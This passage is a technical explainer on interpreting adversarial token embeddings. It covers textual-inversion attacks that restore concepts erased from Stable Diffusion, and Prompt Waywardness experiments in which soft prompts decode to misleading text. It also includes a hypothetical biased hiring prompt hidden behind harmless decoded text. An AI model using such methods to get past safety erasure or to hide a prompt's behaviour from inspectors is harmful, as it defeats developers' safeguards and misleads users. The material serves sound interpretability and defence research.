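# Interpreting learned adversarial token embeddings by decomposing them into words

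## Token embeddings, optimised prompts and erased concepts

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts each word into a list of numbers, a vector called the word's token embedding. The model usually copies this vector from a fixed table that has one row for each word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. But the later arithmetic doesn't require the vector to come from the table, so one can also search for a vector directly, adjusting its numbers a little at a time until the model produces a chosen output. The result is a learned embedding, which almost never matches a row of the table and so has no corresponding word. Some learned embeddings are harmless and convenient, such as a vector that makes an image generator draw one particular toy. Others make a generator draw something its developers had trained it to stop drawing, and anyone who finds such a vector would like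 to know what it represents in ordinary words.

### From prompt to picture

Much of the work on that question uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model from 2022 whose weights anyone can download. Before the model processes a prompt such as "a photo of a church", a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. All five words here are common enough to be single tokens, but a rare word would be split into several. Each token has an identifying number. For example, "puppy" is number 6829 in Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook that goes through the model's code step by step. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start of the prompt and pads the end to reach 77 positions, the fixed length the model uses.

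The vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, and the embedding table holds a row of 768 numbers for each. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* that the vocabulary covers famous people, emojis and the video game Fortnite as well as ordinary words. Looking up "church" means copying its row from the table. That row is the same in every prompt, because at this stage no token has affected any other.

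The text encoder adds context to the token embeddings. It first adds a vector to each one to mark its position, then passes all 77 through a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in which each position can use information from the ones before it. The encoder outputs 77 new vectors of 768 numbers each, which together make up the text embedding $c$. The Calvin notebook replaces the token embedding of "puppy" with that of "cat" and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. The text embedding then changes only from that position onwards, and the picture no longer shows a puppy. Stable Diffusion's developers took the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and kept it fixed, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that released the model.

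The picture starts as random noise. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) designed the architecture to work on a compressed version of the image, the latent, because working directly with pixels takes a lot of computation. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, one forty-eighth as many numbers as the original picture. A denoising network, the U-Net, receives the noisy latent, a step number $t$ and the text embedding $c$, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The sampling program removes some of that noise, and the U-Net makes a new estimate. After perhaps 30 to 50 rounds, a decoder turns the latent into an image that ideally matches the prompt.

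Text enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each layer, a matrix $W_k$ turns the text embedding into "keys" and a matrix $W_v$ turns it into "values". The layer compares every region of the image being generated with the keys and mixes in the values of the tokens that match best, so a region that is becoming a steeple takes in information from "church". Most of the erasure methods described below intervene in these layers.

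To train the U-Net, developers add known noise to the latents of captioned images and penalise wrong estimates. The penalty is the denoising loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,c,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert_2^2\,\right], \qquad z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

- $z$ is the latent of a training image and $c$ the text embedding of its caption.
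- $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $t$ a randomly drawn step that determines how much of it to add.
- $a_t$ is a preset number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as $t$ grows, so that the noised latent $z_t$ ranges from almost clean to almost pure noise.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$ is the U-Net's estimate of the noise, with $\theta$ standing for its weights.
- The double bars give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, captions, steps and noise.

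A caption that fits the picture makes the noise easier to estimate, so the loss also roughly measures how well a text embedding matches a set of images. It is used that way below.

One more device matters for erasure. Left to itself the model follows prompts only loosely, so the sampling program runs the U-Net twice at each step, with the prompt and with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

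$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)]$$

The Calvin notebook sets the scale $s$ to 7.5 or 8. The technique goes by the name of classifier-free guidance.

### Optimising the input instead of the model

Training normally adjusts a model's weights and leaves the input fixed, but one can also freeze the weights and adjust the input. Every operation between the token embeddings and the loss is differentiable, so a computer can work out how the loss would change if any one of the 768 numbers in a token embedding went up slightly. It can then shift each number in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat this thousands of times. This would not work on the tokens themselves, because there is no token halfway between number 6829 and number 6830, whereas the model can process a vector halfway between two embeddings. When the Calvin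 notebook feeds in half of the embedding for "puppy" plus half of the one for "skunk", the prompt yields a cross between the two animals.

In language models this is called prompt tuning. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze Google's language model T5 and placed a short sequence of learned embeddings, called a soft prompt, in front of the input text. If $X_e$ is the matrix of input embeddings and $P_e$ the matrix of learned ones, the model receives $[P_e; X_e]$, and training changes only $P_e$ to raise the probability of the right answer. A soft prompt of five embeddings for the largest T5 has 20,480 parameters, while the model has 11 billion. With a hundred embeddings, prompt tuning on that model did as well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as retraining all the weights. Even a single embedding gave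 strong results. Evidently, a large network's behaviour is easy to change through its input when the input embeddings can be chosen freely.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, applied the idea to image generators and called it textual inversion. The user supplies three to five pictures of, say, a toy cat. A pseudo-word $S_*$, which has no row in the table, gets a starting vector from a rough description such as "cat" and a place in neutral sentences like "A photo of $S_*$". The search then looks for the vector that makes the denoising loss on these pictures as small as possible:

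$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $c(v)$ is the text embedding of the sentence with $v$ in place of $S_*$. The loss is the same as before, but it is now minimised over $v$. After 5,000 steps, one can use the pseudo-word in prompts like any other word, as in "an oil painting of a $S_*$ hanging on the wall". Gal and colleagues used an earlier latent diffusion model with a different text encoder, but the procedure also works with Stable Diffusion.

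In one comparison, they had people describe the same objects in at most 12 words, or at most 30, so that an artist could recreate them, and fed the descriptions to the model. The pictures missed details that the learned embedding had captured, such as the colour pattern of a teapot, and a skull mug was hard to describe in language at all. A learned embedding can therefore hold visual information that a sensible caption leaves out, so some loss is to be expected when translating it into words. The obvious shortcut, naming the token with the nearest embedding, also mostly fails.

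The word "adversarial" refers to the purpose of the search; the procedure itself is not hostile. Suppose developers have fine-tuned a model so that it no longer draws churches, and someone runs textual inversion on it with pictures of churches. The resulting vector is adversarial because it was optimised to bring out behaviour the developers had tried to remove. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied standard textual inversion to such models in this way. This attack requires access to the model's weights, which the search needs to compute gradients. Customers of a web service also couldn't insert the vector, because they can only type text. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its method, SubAttack, which builds adversarial embeddings as weighted sums of words, from attacks that look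 for a string of real tokens to add to the prompt. Those strings are text, though not always text that a person can understand.

### Erasing a concept

A developer may want a generator to lose a concept because an artist objects to imitation or because the images are unsafe. Retraining on filtered data is thorough but takes a lot of compute. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the figure for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 GPU-hours, and found that the model still produced explicit images. Filtering the finished images takes little compute, but anyone who has the code can switch the filter off.

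Deleting the word from the embedding table does not make the model forget the concept either, according to *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), because textual inversion can find a new vector for the concept. Deletion also harms other concepts whose names share tokens with the deleted one. For example, removing "Hillary Clinton" may stop prompts for "Bill Clinton" from working.

Concept erasure changes a model's weights, either through a short round of fine-tuning or by editing them directly. The resulting model, called an erased or unlearned model, is supposed to no longer produce the concept but draw everything else as before. Four erasure methods come up often.

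ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, runs guidance backwards. A frozen copy of the original U-Net, with weights $\theta^*$, estimates the noise with and without the concept $c$, and training pulls the new U-Net's estimate for $c$ towards

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The prompt "church" then steers the picture away from churches. A variant called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artistic styles that the prompt mentions by name. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes the concept more globally.

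UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve for new cross-attention matrices in a single calculation that takes less than a minute. The aim is that an artist's name should yield the keys and values of some neutral term such as "art":

$$\min_W \sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_*\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\rVert_2^2$$

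$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $c_*$ the replacement and $P$ the list of concepts to preserve. The two sums cover only the concepts in these lists, so they don't directly constrain what the new matrices do with other inputs, such as a prompt containing a learned embedding.

FMN (Forget-Me-Not), by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tunes the U-Net to minimise the cross-attention weight on the tokens that name the concept. This can take as little as 30 seconds. SPM, from *One-Dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (2023), adds a very small trainable module to the network. The module suppresses the concept and can be moved to another model without retraining.

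All four change the U-Net and leave the text encoder alone. An erased model therefore turns "a photo of a church" into the same tokens, token embeddings and text embedding as the original model, and only the U-Net's response differs. This makes interpretation easier, because the words available for describing a learned embedding have the same vectors in every one of these models. The erased models that Chen and colleagues attack mostly come as files containing only the U-Net, in siyich's *Unlearned (concept-erased) diffusion checkpoints* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some methods, such as AdvUnlearn, do edit the text encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that erasure in the text encoder held up best against attacks, so findings about the U-Net methods may not apply to it.

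The four methods all date from 2023. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) apply erasure to newer kinds of image generator, but ESD and UCE remain standard points of comparison, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

### Counting how often the concept comes back

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of generated images in which a classifier detects the erased concept. Chen and colleagues prepared 900 pairs of a prompt and a random seed for churches, 900 for Van Gogh's style and 300 for garbage trucks, and checked that the original model generated the concept from every pair. They then ran the pairs through the erased models with the learned embedding in place of the concept's name. To detect objects, they used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network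 trained on ImageNet photos. For Van Gogh's style, they used a classifier of painting styles and counted an image as a success if Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three predictions.

The rate means little until one knows how often an erased model draws the concept from the plain prompt, with no attack at all. Chen and colleagues measured that too, in per cent:

| Erased concept | ESD | FMN | UCE | SPM |
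|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 9.33 | 51.56 | 6.55 | 43.78 |
| Van Gogh | 5.78 | 21.56 | 71.44 | 43.78 |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 41.33 | 11.33 | 12.67 |

After FMN, the model still generates a church about half the time, and after UCE the classifier finds Van Gogh in 71% of the pictures. Recovering these concepts shows little because they were never fully erased. The informative cases are those with a low starting rate, such as ESD on garbage trucks.

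Classifiers also make mistakes, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet has separate categories for churches and monasteries, and a classifier could put a picture of an abbey in either. Allowing the classifier three guesses makes the test of painting style lenient. SubAttack learns five embeddings per concept, and an attack counts as successful if any one of them works, so there are five chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly found a church in 2% of churchless pictures, and the errors were independent, there would be at least one false alarm in $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10%, of the pairs. Gaps of a few percentage points between methods are therefore weak evidence, but errors on that scale could not explain a jump from 10% to 80%.

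### What one wants to know about the vector

Learned embeddings can get around ESD, although Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that users could not do so even with access to the weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) brought erased concepts back by another route, running ESD's own training in reverse. But a success rate establishes only that some vector works, and leaves open which words describe a vector that brings the church back.

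The answer has practical value for anyone who has to repair the model or decide whether to release it. If the vector amounts to "chapel" plus "cathedral", the erasure removed a name but missed its synonyms, and the developer can add them to the list. *CRCE* (2025) attributes a similar weakness to ESD, which targets the named concept without regard to related ones. If the vector blends many words that individually have little to do with churches, a longer list will achieve little and may spoil the results of harmless prompts. Words may also fail to account for the effect. Textual inversion can reproduce a mug that is unlikely to have been in the training data, so a vector fitted to pictures of churches may itself contain some of the visual information from them.

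## Reading an embedding by its nearest token

The simplest way to put a learned embedding into words is to reverse the embedding table lookup. A program compares the vector with every row of the table and prints the token whose row is most similar, or the top five or ten. For a soft prompt of several vectors, it treats each position separately and joins the best matches. This is nearest-token decoding, which *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes as a way to "unembed" a soft prompt. It needs no training and no images, so people usually try it first.

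### Three measures of nearness

"Most like it" can mean at least three things. If $v$ is the learned embedding and $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, the program can choose

$$\arg\max_i\; v\cdot e_i, \qquad \arg\max_i\; \frac{v\cdot e_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \arg\min_i\; \lVert v-e_i\rVert .$$

The dot product favours tokens that point the same way as $v$, but also tokens whose own embeddings are long. Cosine similarity divides by both lengths and so compares only directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The three can disagree, as in this example with invented two-dimensional embeddings and $v = (3, 3)$:

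| Token | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chapel | (1, 1) | 6 | **1.00** | 2.83 |
| abbey | (3, 2) | 15 | 0.98 | **1.00** |
| tower | (5, 1) | **18** | 0.83 | 2.83 |

Each token wins once. The disagreement comes entirely from the tokens' lengths, because

$$\lVert v-e_i\rVert^2 = \lVert v\rVert^2 - 2\,v\cdot e_i + \lVert e_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every token. If all tokens had the same length, the last term would be too, and all three measures would give the same ranking. *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) reports that most lengths in CLIP's table fall between around 0.25 and 0.45. The top of that range is nearly twice the bottom, which is enough to change which token ranks first when two are close.

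A learned embedding can be far longer than the token embeddings. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a textual inversion embedding more than 50 times as long as the average embedding of the attribute words it examined. At that length, Euclidean distance hardly distinguishes between tokens. If $v$ is 50 times as long as every token, all the distances lie between 49 and 51 token lengths, so the farthest token is at most about 4% farther away than the nearest.

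Cosine avoids this problem, and *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives another reason to prefer it. The paper finds that a token's meaning lies mainly in the direction of its embedding, and that standard textual inversion produces embeddings that are too long. But the directions drift too. A learned embedding for a cat can turn away from "cat" and "kitten", and then no measure will put those words back at the top of the list.

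### Sensible neighbours, unreadable sequences

Lester and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the tokens nearest to each vector in their soft prompts for T5. A vector's five nearest tokens were usually related to each other. For one vector they were "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and for another they were "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space didn't have related neighbours, so training had apparently made the prompt vectors resemble words.

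They also found words related to the task among the nearest neighbours. For classification tasks, they often started training from the embeddings of the possible answers, and these labels were often still among the nearest neighbours afterwards. When training started from random numbers or random common words, the labels could still appear, typically as neighbours of several vectors at once. In prompts for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature and science, words like "science", "technology" and "engineering" were frequent.

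However, the decoded prompts made little sense when read from left to right. Nothing in them resembled an instruction, and in long prompts several vectors had the same nearest token. Lester and colleagues suggest that these long prompts may have more capacity than the task needs, or that the model cannot easily tie information to a particular position.

A label may also persist as the nearest token after training simply because the search started there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this can happen in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to make language models imitate versions of themselves that had gone through reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics problems. Across six models, 84 to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word. In five of the six, the vectors had still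 moved far from that token, to a median cosine of 0.25 to 0.34, or an angle of 70 to 76 degrees.

It may seem odd that a vector can turn so far without acquiring a new nearest word, but the geometry allows it. Write the learned embedding as $v = e_0 + u$, where $e_0$ is the starting token and $u$ is everything the training added. If $u$ is perpendicular to all the token embeddings, then

$$v\cdot e_i = e_0\cdot e_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert v-e_i\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert e_0-e_i\rVert^2 ,$$

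and the starting token stays in first place by cosine and by Euclidean distance, however long $u$ becomes. A real vocabulary has too many tokens for $u$ to be exactly perpendicular to all of them. But in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so a version of this effect is to be expected. Nearest-token decoding then reports $e_0$, which the experimenter chose, and misses $u$, which contains everything the training contributed.

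The sixth model, GPT-OSS, behaved differently. Its vectors hardly changed direction (cosine 0.999), though their lengths may have changed, which cosine doesn't measure. Yet the trained prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the model's next-word predictions and those of its reinforcement-trained version, while the untrained starting vectors closed 2%. The trained prompt mainly made the model check its intermediate results, raising the probability of "But", "Check" and question marks. The nearest tokens are still the starting tokens, so reading them doesn't reveal this effect. Written instructions to check each step describe the behaviour correctly, but they closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

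### Prompt Waywardness

In the examples so far, the nearest token was uninformative by accident, but it can also be made so deliberately. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found in *Prompt Waywardness* that one can, for the most part, choose the decoded text in advance.

Their hypothesis concerns a frozen language model $M$, a task with dataset $D$, and soft prompts of $L$ vectors. Let $\ell(p; D)$ be the model's loss on the task with prompt $p$, and $p^*$ the best prompt that an unrestricted search can find. The Prompt Waywardness hypothesis is that for all $L$, $M$ and $D$ there is a small number $\Delta$ such that, for *any* text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde p$ satisfies

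$$\left|\,\ell(\tilde p; D^{\text{test}}) - \ell(p^*; D^{\text{test}})\,\right| < \Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{decode}(\tilde p) = t .$$

A prompt can work almost as well as the best one and still decode to any text, including a description of a different task or the opposite task.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\tilde p = \arg\min_{p}\; \ell(p; D^{\text{train}}) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - E(t)\rVert_2^2}{L}$$

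$E(t)$ is the token embeddings of the chosen text. The first term rewards solving the task, the second penalises straying from the text, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.01 worked for all the tasks.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and five classification tasks: rating film reviews on a two-point scale (SST-2) and a five-point scale (SST-5), sorting news by topic (AGNews), telling subjective from objective sentences (Subj), and naming the type of answer a question calls for (TREC). The target texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The researchers trained a prompt for every combination of task and text with three random seeds, and for comparison an unrestricted prompt of the same length that started from the same text.

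They scored the decoded text by F1, a measure of word overlap that reaches 100 when it matches the target. At 94, typically one word is wrong. Averaged over all texts and seeds, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted (%) | Accuracy, tied to an irrelevant text (%) | Match with the text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
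| Subj | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One news-sorting prompt decoded word for word to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and had an accuracy of 89.2%. A prompt for rating film reviews decoded to a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range. TREC was the hardest case, with more wrong words and a slightly larger loss of accuracy.

Prompts did not work better near a text that describes the task correctly. Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions of each task and repeated the experiment with them. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5%, the same as for the irrelevant texts. So for prompts of this kind, a decoded text that fits the task is not evidence that the text has anything to do with how the prompt works.

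With only four vectors, it was hard to match the text while keeping the accuracy, and F1 stayed below 60. With about 14 or more, the match was almost perfect, with little loss of accuracy. Misleading prompts also reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion. Today's models are far larger, and nothing in this trend suggests that their embeddings would be easier to read.

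These experiments show that misleading prompts exist and that a standard search finds them when its loss includes a second term, but not how often a search without that term ends up with one. The coherent neighbours that Lester and colleagues found came from ordinary training, and some of them related to the task. But someone who receives a soft prompt from a stranger can't tell from the vectors alone which kind of search produced it.

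### Why one word covers many behaviours

Many vectors must share the same nearest token, because the vocabulary is finite and the space of vectors is infinite. Khashabi and colleagues prove the slightly stronger claim that every token has a whole region to itself. Suppose the token closest to "church" is "chapel", at a distance of 1. A vector less than 0.5 away from "church" is then more than 0.5 away from every other token, since otherwise the path from "church" through the vector to that token would be shorter than 1. Infinitely many vectors are this close to "church", and all of them therefore decode to it.

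The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This includes Euclidean distance and the angle between two vectors, so the proof also covers cosine. It doesn't cover the dot product, which Khashabi and colleagues use to define decoding. Under the dot product, some tokens may have no region. If a token's embedding is exactly the average of two others, its dot product with any vector is the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than both. The evidence for the dot product comes only from the experiments.

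Having infinitely many vectors near "church" isn't enough by itself either, because they could all have the same effect as the word. Most small changes to an embedding do seem to be harmless. But among the hundreds of directions in which one could move from "church", there may be a few in which a small step changes the output a great deal, and gradient descent is very good at finding such directions. Khashabi and colleagues attribute them to the model's depth. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a small difference in it. Their results on model size fit this explanation, but larger GPT-2 models are wider as well as deeper, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

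*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) finds that soft prompts can be very effective even in untrained networks. A network with random weights has not learned what any word means, so the effect of a soft prompt there can't depend on its resemblance to words. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* proves that soft prompts can do strictly less than retraining the weights. For instance, they can't change the relative attention a model gives to the other parts of the input. But the same paper finds that the space of vectors is more expressive than the space of tokens, and this difference is enough to make the nearest token a poor guide to what a vector does.

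### Harmless text for a harmful prompt

Khashabi and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this. In their example, a company sells a soft prompt that makes a language model rank job applications but, by design or by accident, disadvantages a minority group. The company reassures its customers by showing them the decoded prompt, which fairly describes ranking applicants by qualifications and merit. The customers try a few applications, none from that group, and notice nothing wrong. The decoded text is harmful here because the customers might have tested more thoroughly without it.

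This is a thought experiment, since the prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained only classified reviews, news and questions. But the same search would work for any behaviour that can be expressed as a loss, and soft prompts already have a legitimate use in hiding text. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) converts system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, into soft prompts so that competitors can't copy them. The chatbot behaves as before, but the original wording is nearly impossible to recover. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* that soft prompts could become a security weakness in deployed language models.

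For image models with erased concepts, the corresponding risk is a file containing a learned embedding whose nearest token is "strawberry" but which makes the model draw what its developers removed. A website that screened uploaded embeddings by their nearest tokens would let the file through. Generating images with the embedding would be a better check, though, like the customers' test, it can only catch what the chosen prompts bring out.

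### The same effect in image models

In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) looked for waywardness in three models that work with images: Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images; OWL-v2, which finds objects in a photo from a text description; and the Data Filtering Networks version of CLIP, which classifies images. All three accept learned embeddings because they have a text encoder.

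The concepts came from four standard image collections, ten from each, and included a harp, a pelican, a doughnut and a particular toy duck. For each concept, the search started from each of ten ordinary words, the anchors, only one of which fitted the concept. The search also had to stay close to its anchor:

$$\frac{\lVert v - e_{\text{anchor}}\rVert_2}{\min_{w \neq \text{anchor}} \lVert e_w - e_{\text{anchor}}\rVert_2} \;\le\; \delta$$

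The denominator is the distance from the anchor to the closest other token. At $\delta = 0.5$ the vector can move at most half that distance, so the anchor is certain to stay the nearest token, by the argument about "church" and "chapel". There were 4,800 trained embeddings, covering forty concepts, ten anchors, three models and four values of $\delta$ between 0.1 and 1. Each search used eight pictures of the concept and adjusted four vectors together, so the results may not carry over exactly to textual inversion with a single vector.

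Performance levelled off at a distance of $\delta = 0.5$ from the anchor, where the anchor was still the nearest token. Whether the anchor fitted the concept made no noticeable difference. A vector close to "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase, and vectors close to quite different words sometimes produced almost the same picture.

Trabucco and colleagues judged the generated images by having another CLIP model classify them among the collection's ten concepts. This is an easy test, since a picture only has to look more like a vase than like a clock or a boot. On real photos, the classifier was right 89 to 99% of the time. A poor likeness could still pass, but the test is adequate for showing that the image generator didn't draw the anchor.

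They also traced where in the text encoder the meaning changes. In one example, the anchor was "strawberry" and the target was a sombrero. When they cut the encoder off after its early layers and passed the unfinished result to the image generator, it drew strawberries. As they included more layers, the internal vectors moved away from the anchor, and by layer 24 the picture showed a sombrero. In their plots for other concepts, the vectors likewise grouped by anchor up to about layer 16 and by target in the last layers. This helps explain why nearest-token decoding fails. It compares vectors before the first layer, where the difference between the learned vector and "strawberry" is still small, and the last layers make that difference large.

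Trabucco and colleagues conclude that such embeddings resemble adversarial attacks on the text encoder more than they resemble new words, mainly because the embeddings don't transfer between models. They fitted a linear map from one model's token embeddings to another's, using more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words transferred with little loss. One model's embedding of "dog", for example, worked in the other models nearly as well as their own. The learned embeddings mostly did not transfer. Even without the restriction to a neighbourhood, embeddings learned by Stable Diffusion reached at most 28% of normal performance in object detection and 59% in classification. The best result in any direction was 84%, for embeddings transferred from classification to generation. A nonlinear map did no better.

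As a control, they shifted the embeddings of ordinary words by small random amounts. These transferred about as well as the words themselves, so distance from a token doesn't explain the failure to transfer. This is good evidence, but the map was fitted only to tokens, so it may preserve the anchor's part of a vector and lose the part that the search added. A randomly shifted "strawberry" would still transfer, because only the original word's part of the vector matters. The failure may therefore be due to the map as well as the embeddings. It also occurred between models with different text encoders. The erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the previous section share one encoder, so an embedding is more likely to work in several of them.

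### Vectors far from every word

The embeddings in these experiments stay near a word because the search keeps them there. Bailey and colleagues found that soft prompts otherwise occupy parts of the space distinct from those of natural language, and they warn that comparing soft prompts directly with text may mislead. Both findings can be true because working vectors exist close to every word that anyone has tried and also far from all words. Where a search ends up depends on its starting point and restrictions.

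*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a post on a researcher's own website, describes a soft prompt whose correct reading is known. It consisted of four vectors trained to make the language model Gemma 3 4B act as though it had received the instruction "Be concise." The soft prompt closed 97% of the gap to the predictions the model makes with the real instruction. The best matches in the vocabulary were "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character meaning "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", all with a cosine of about 0.09. None of these relates to brevity, and the nearly equal scores suggest that their order is accidental.

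A cosine of 0.09 with the nearest token is far below what is typical for ordinary tokens. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) found that the median cosine between an ordinary token and its nearest other token was 0.55 to 0.63 in the language models they examined. The median was only 0.11 to 0.14 for vectors from speech adapters, which are small trained layers that turn recorded speech into inputs for a language model to transcribe. Even so, with the best adapter, the model got only about 3% of the words wrong on clear recordings. In Gemma 2, only 2 of 12,000 speech vectors had any token among their ten nearest neighbours, and all the other neighbours were speech vectors.

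On both the Gemma models and Qwen2.5, the speech vectors pointed away from all words. They were about as long as token embeddings on Gemma, but nearly 13 times as long on Qwen2.5. Speech is a special case, since there is no reason for a vector representing a fraction of a second of sound to resemble a word. Still, these results clearly show that a language model can make good use of inputs that are nowhere near its vocabulary.

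Kielian and colleagues also tried to transfer the speech vectors to a second language model, using maps fitted to tokens. Some of these maps placed the vectors as close to the second model's tokens as real tokens are to each other, with cosines up to 0.63, but the transcriptions were still useless. High similarity to a token therefore doesn't guarantee that a vector still works, let alone that the token explains it.

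### What nearest tokens are still good for

The list of nearest tokens is quick to produce and can be worth checking, but the scores are often more useful than the words. If ordinary tokens in a model have neighbours at a cosine of 0.6 and the learned embedding's best match is at 0.1, no single word in the vocabulary corresponds to the embedding, and the top match should be given no weight. A high score means that the embedding is close to a word, but it may still do something else entirely, as the strawberry that produced a sombrero shows.

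It also helps to repeat the search from several unrelated starting words. A neighbour that appears only when the search began with it is probably left over from the start. One that appears from different starts is harder to dismiss, so the labels that Lester and colleagues found after random starts are better evidence than the labels they used as starting points. Words that recur across many vectors, like "science" and "technology" in the BoolQ prompts, can also indicate a general subject even when no single vector is readable.

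The errors in Khashabi and colleagues' experiments are similarly informative. Decoded prompts for rating film reviews repeatedly contained the word "terrible" where the target text did not, once in a sentence about sheep and once in the middle of the C++ code. A prompt for sorting news contained the word "Category". These words plausibly come from the tasks, because nothing in the target texts would account for them. But "GoPro" and "Messi" also appeared, so even here one has to know the task to pick out the sensible words, and someone examining an unknown embedding doesn't know it.

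Any word from the list is at most a guess, which one can test by typing the word into the prompt and seeing whether it has the same effect as the vector. If the model has been erased, the word should also be tried in the original model, since the erasure may have disabled the word itself. Even a correct guess often explains only a small part of the vector. A token with cosine $k$ to the learned embedding accounts for $k^2$ of the embedding's squared length, which is about 1% at 0.09 and 12% at 0.34, the upper end of the range that Zhang and colleagues measured. Accounting for more of the vector takes more than one word, which is why it is written as a weighted sum of many.

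## Writing an embedding as a weighted sum of words

Once the search for a learned embedding $v$ has finished, one can look for token embeddings that add up to it. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens, the task is to find coefficients $r_1, \dots, r_n$ such that

$$v = r_1e_1 + r_2e_2 + \dots + r_ne_n .$$

The tokens with the largest coefficients then serve as the interpretation of the embedding. The weighted sum can nearly always match the embedding exactly, so an exact match doesn't show that the interpretation is correct or make this method stricter than naming the nearest word.

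### Every vector has infinitely many decompositions

The equation has to hold for each number in the vector separately. For Google's language model BERT, this means 30,522 coefficients have to satisfy 768 conditions. Unless all the token embeddings lie in a smaller subspace, every vector has an exact decomposition, whether it consists of random numbers or makes a model generate churches again. The coefficients can then still vary in 29,754 independent ways without changing the sum, or in 48,640 ways with the 49,408 tokens of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

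Two dimensions and three tokens are enough to see the problem:

$$a=(1,0), \qquad b=(0,1), \qquad c=(1,1).$$

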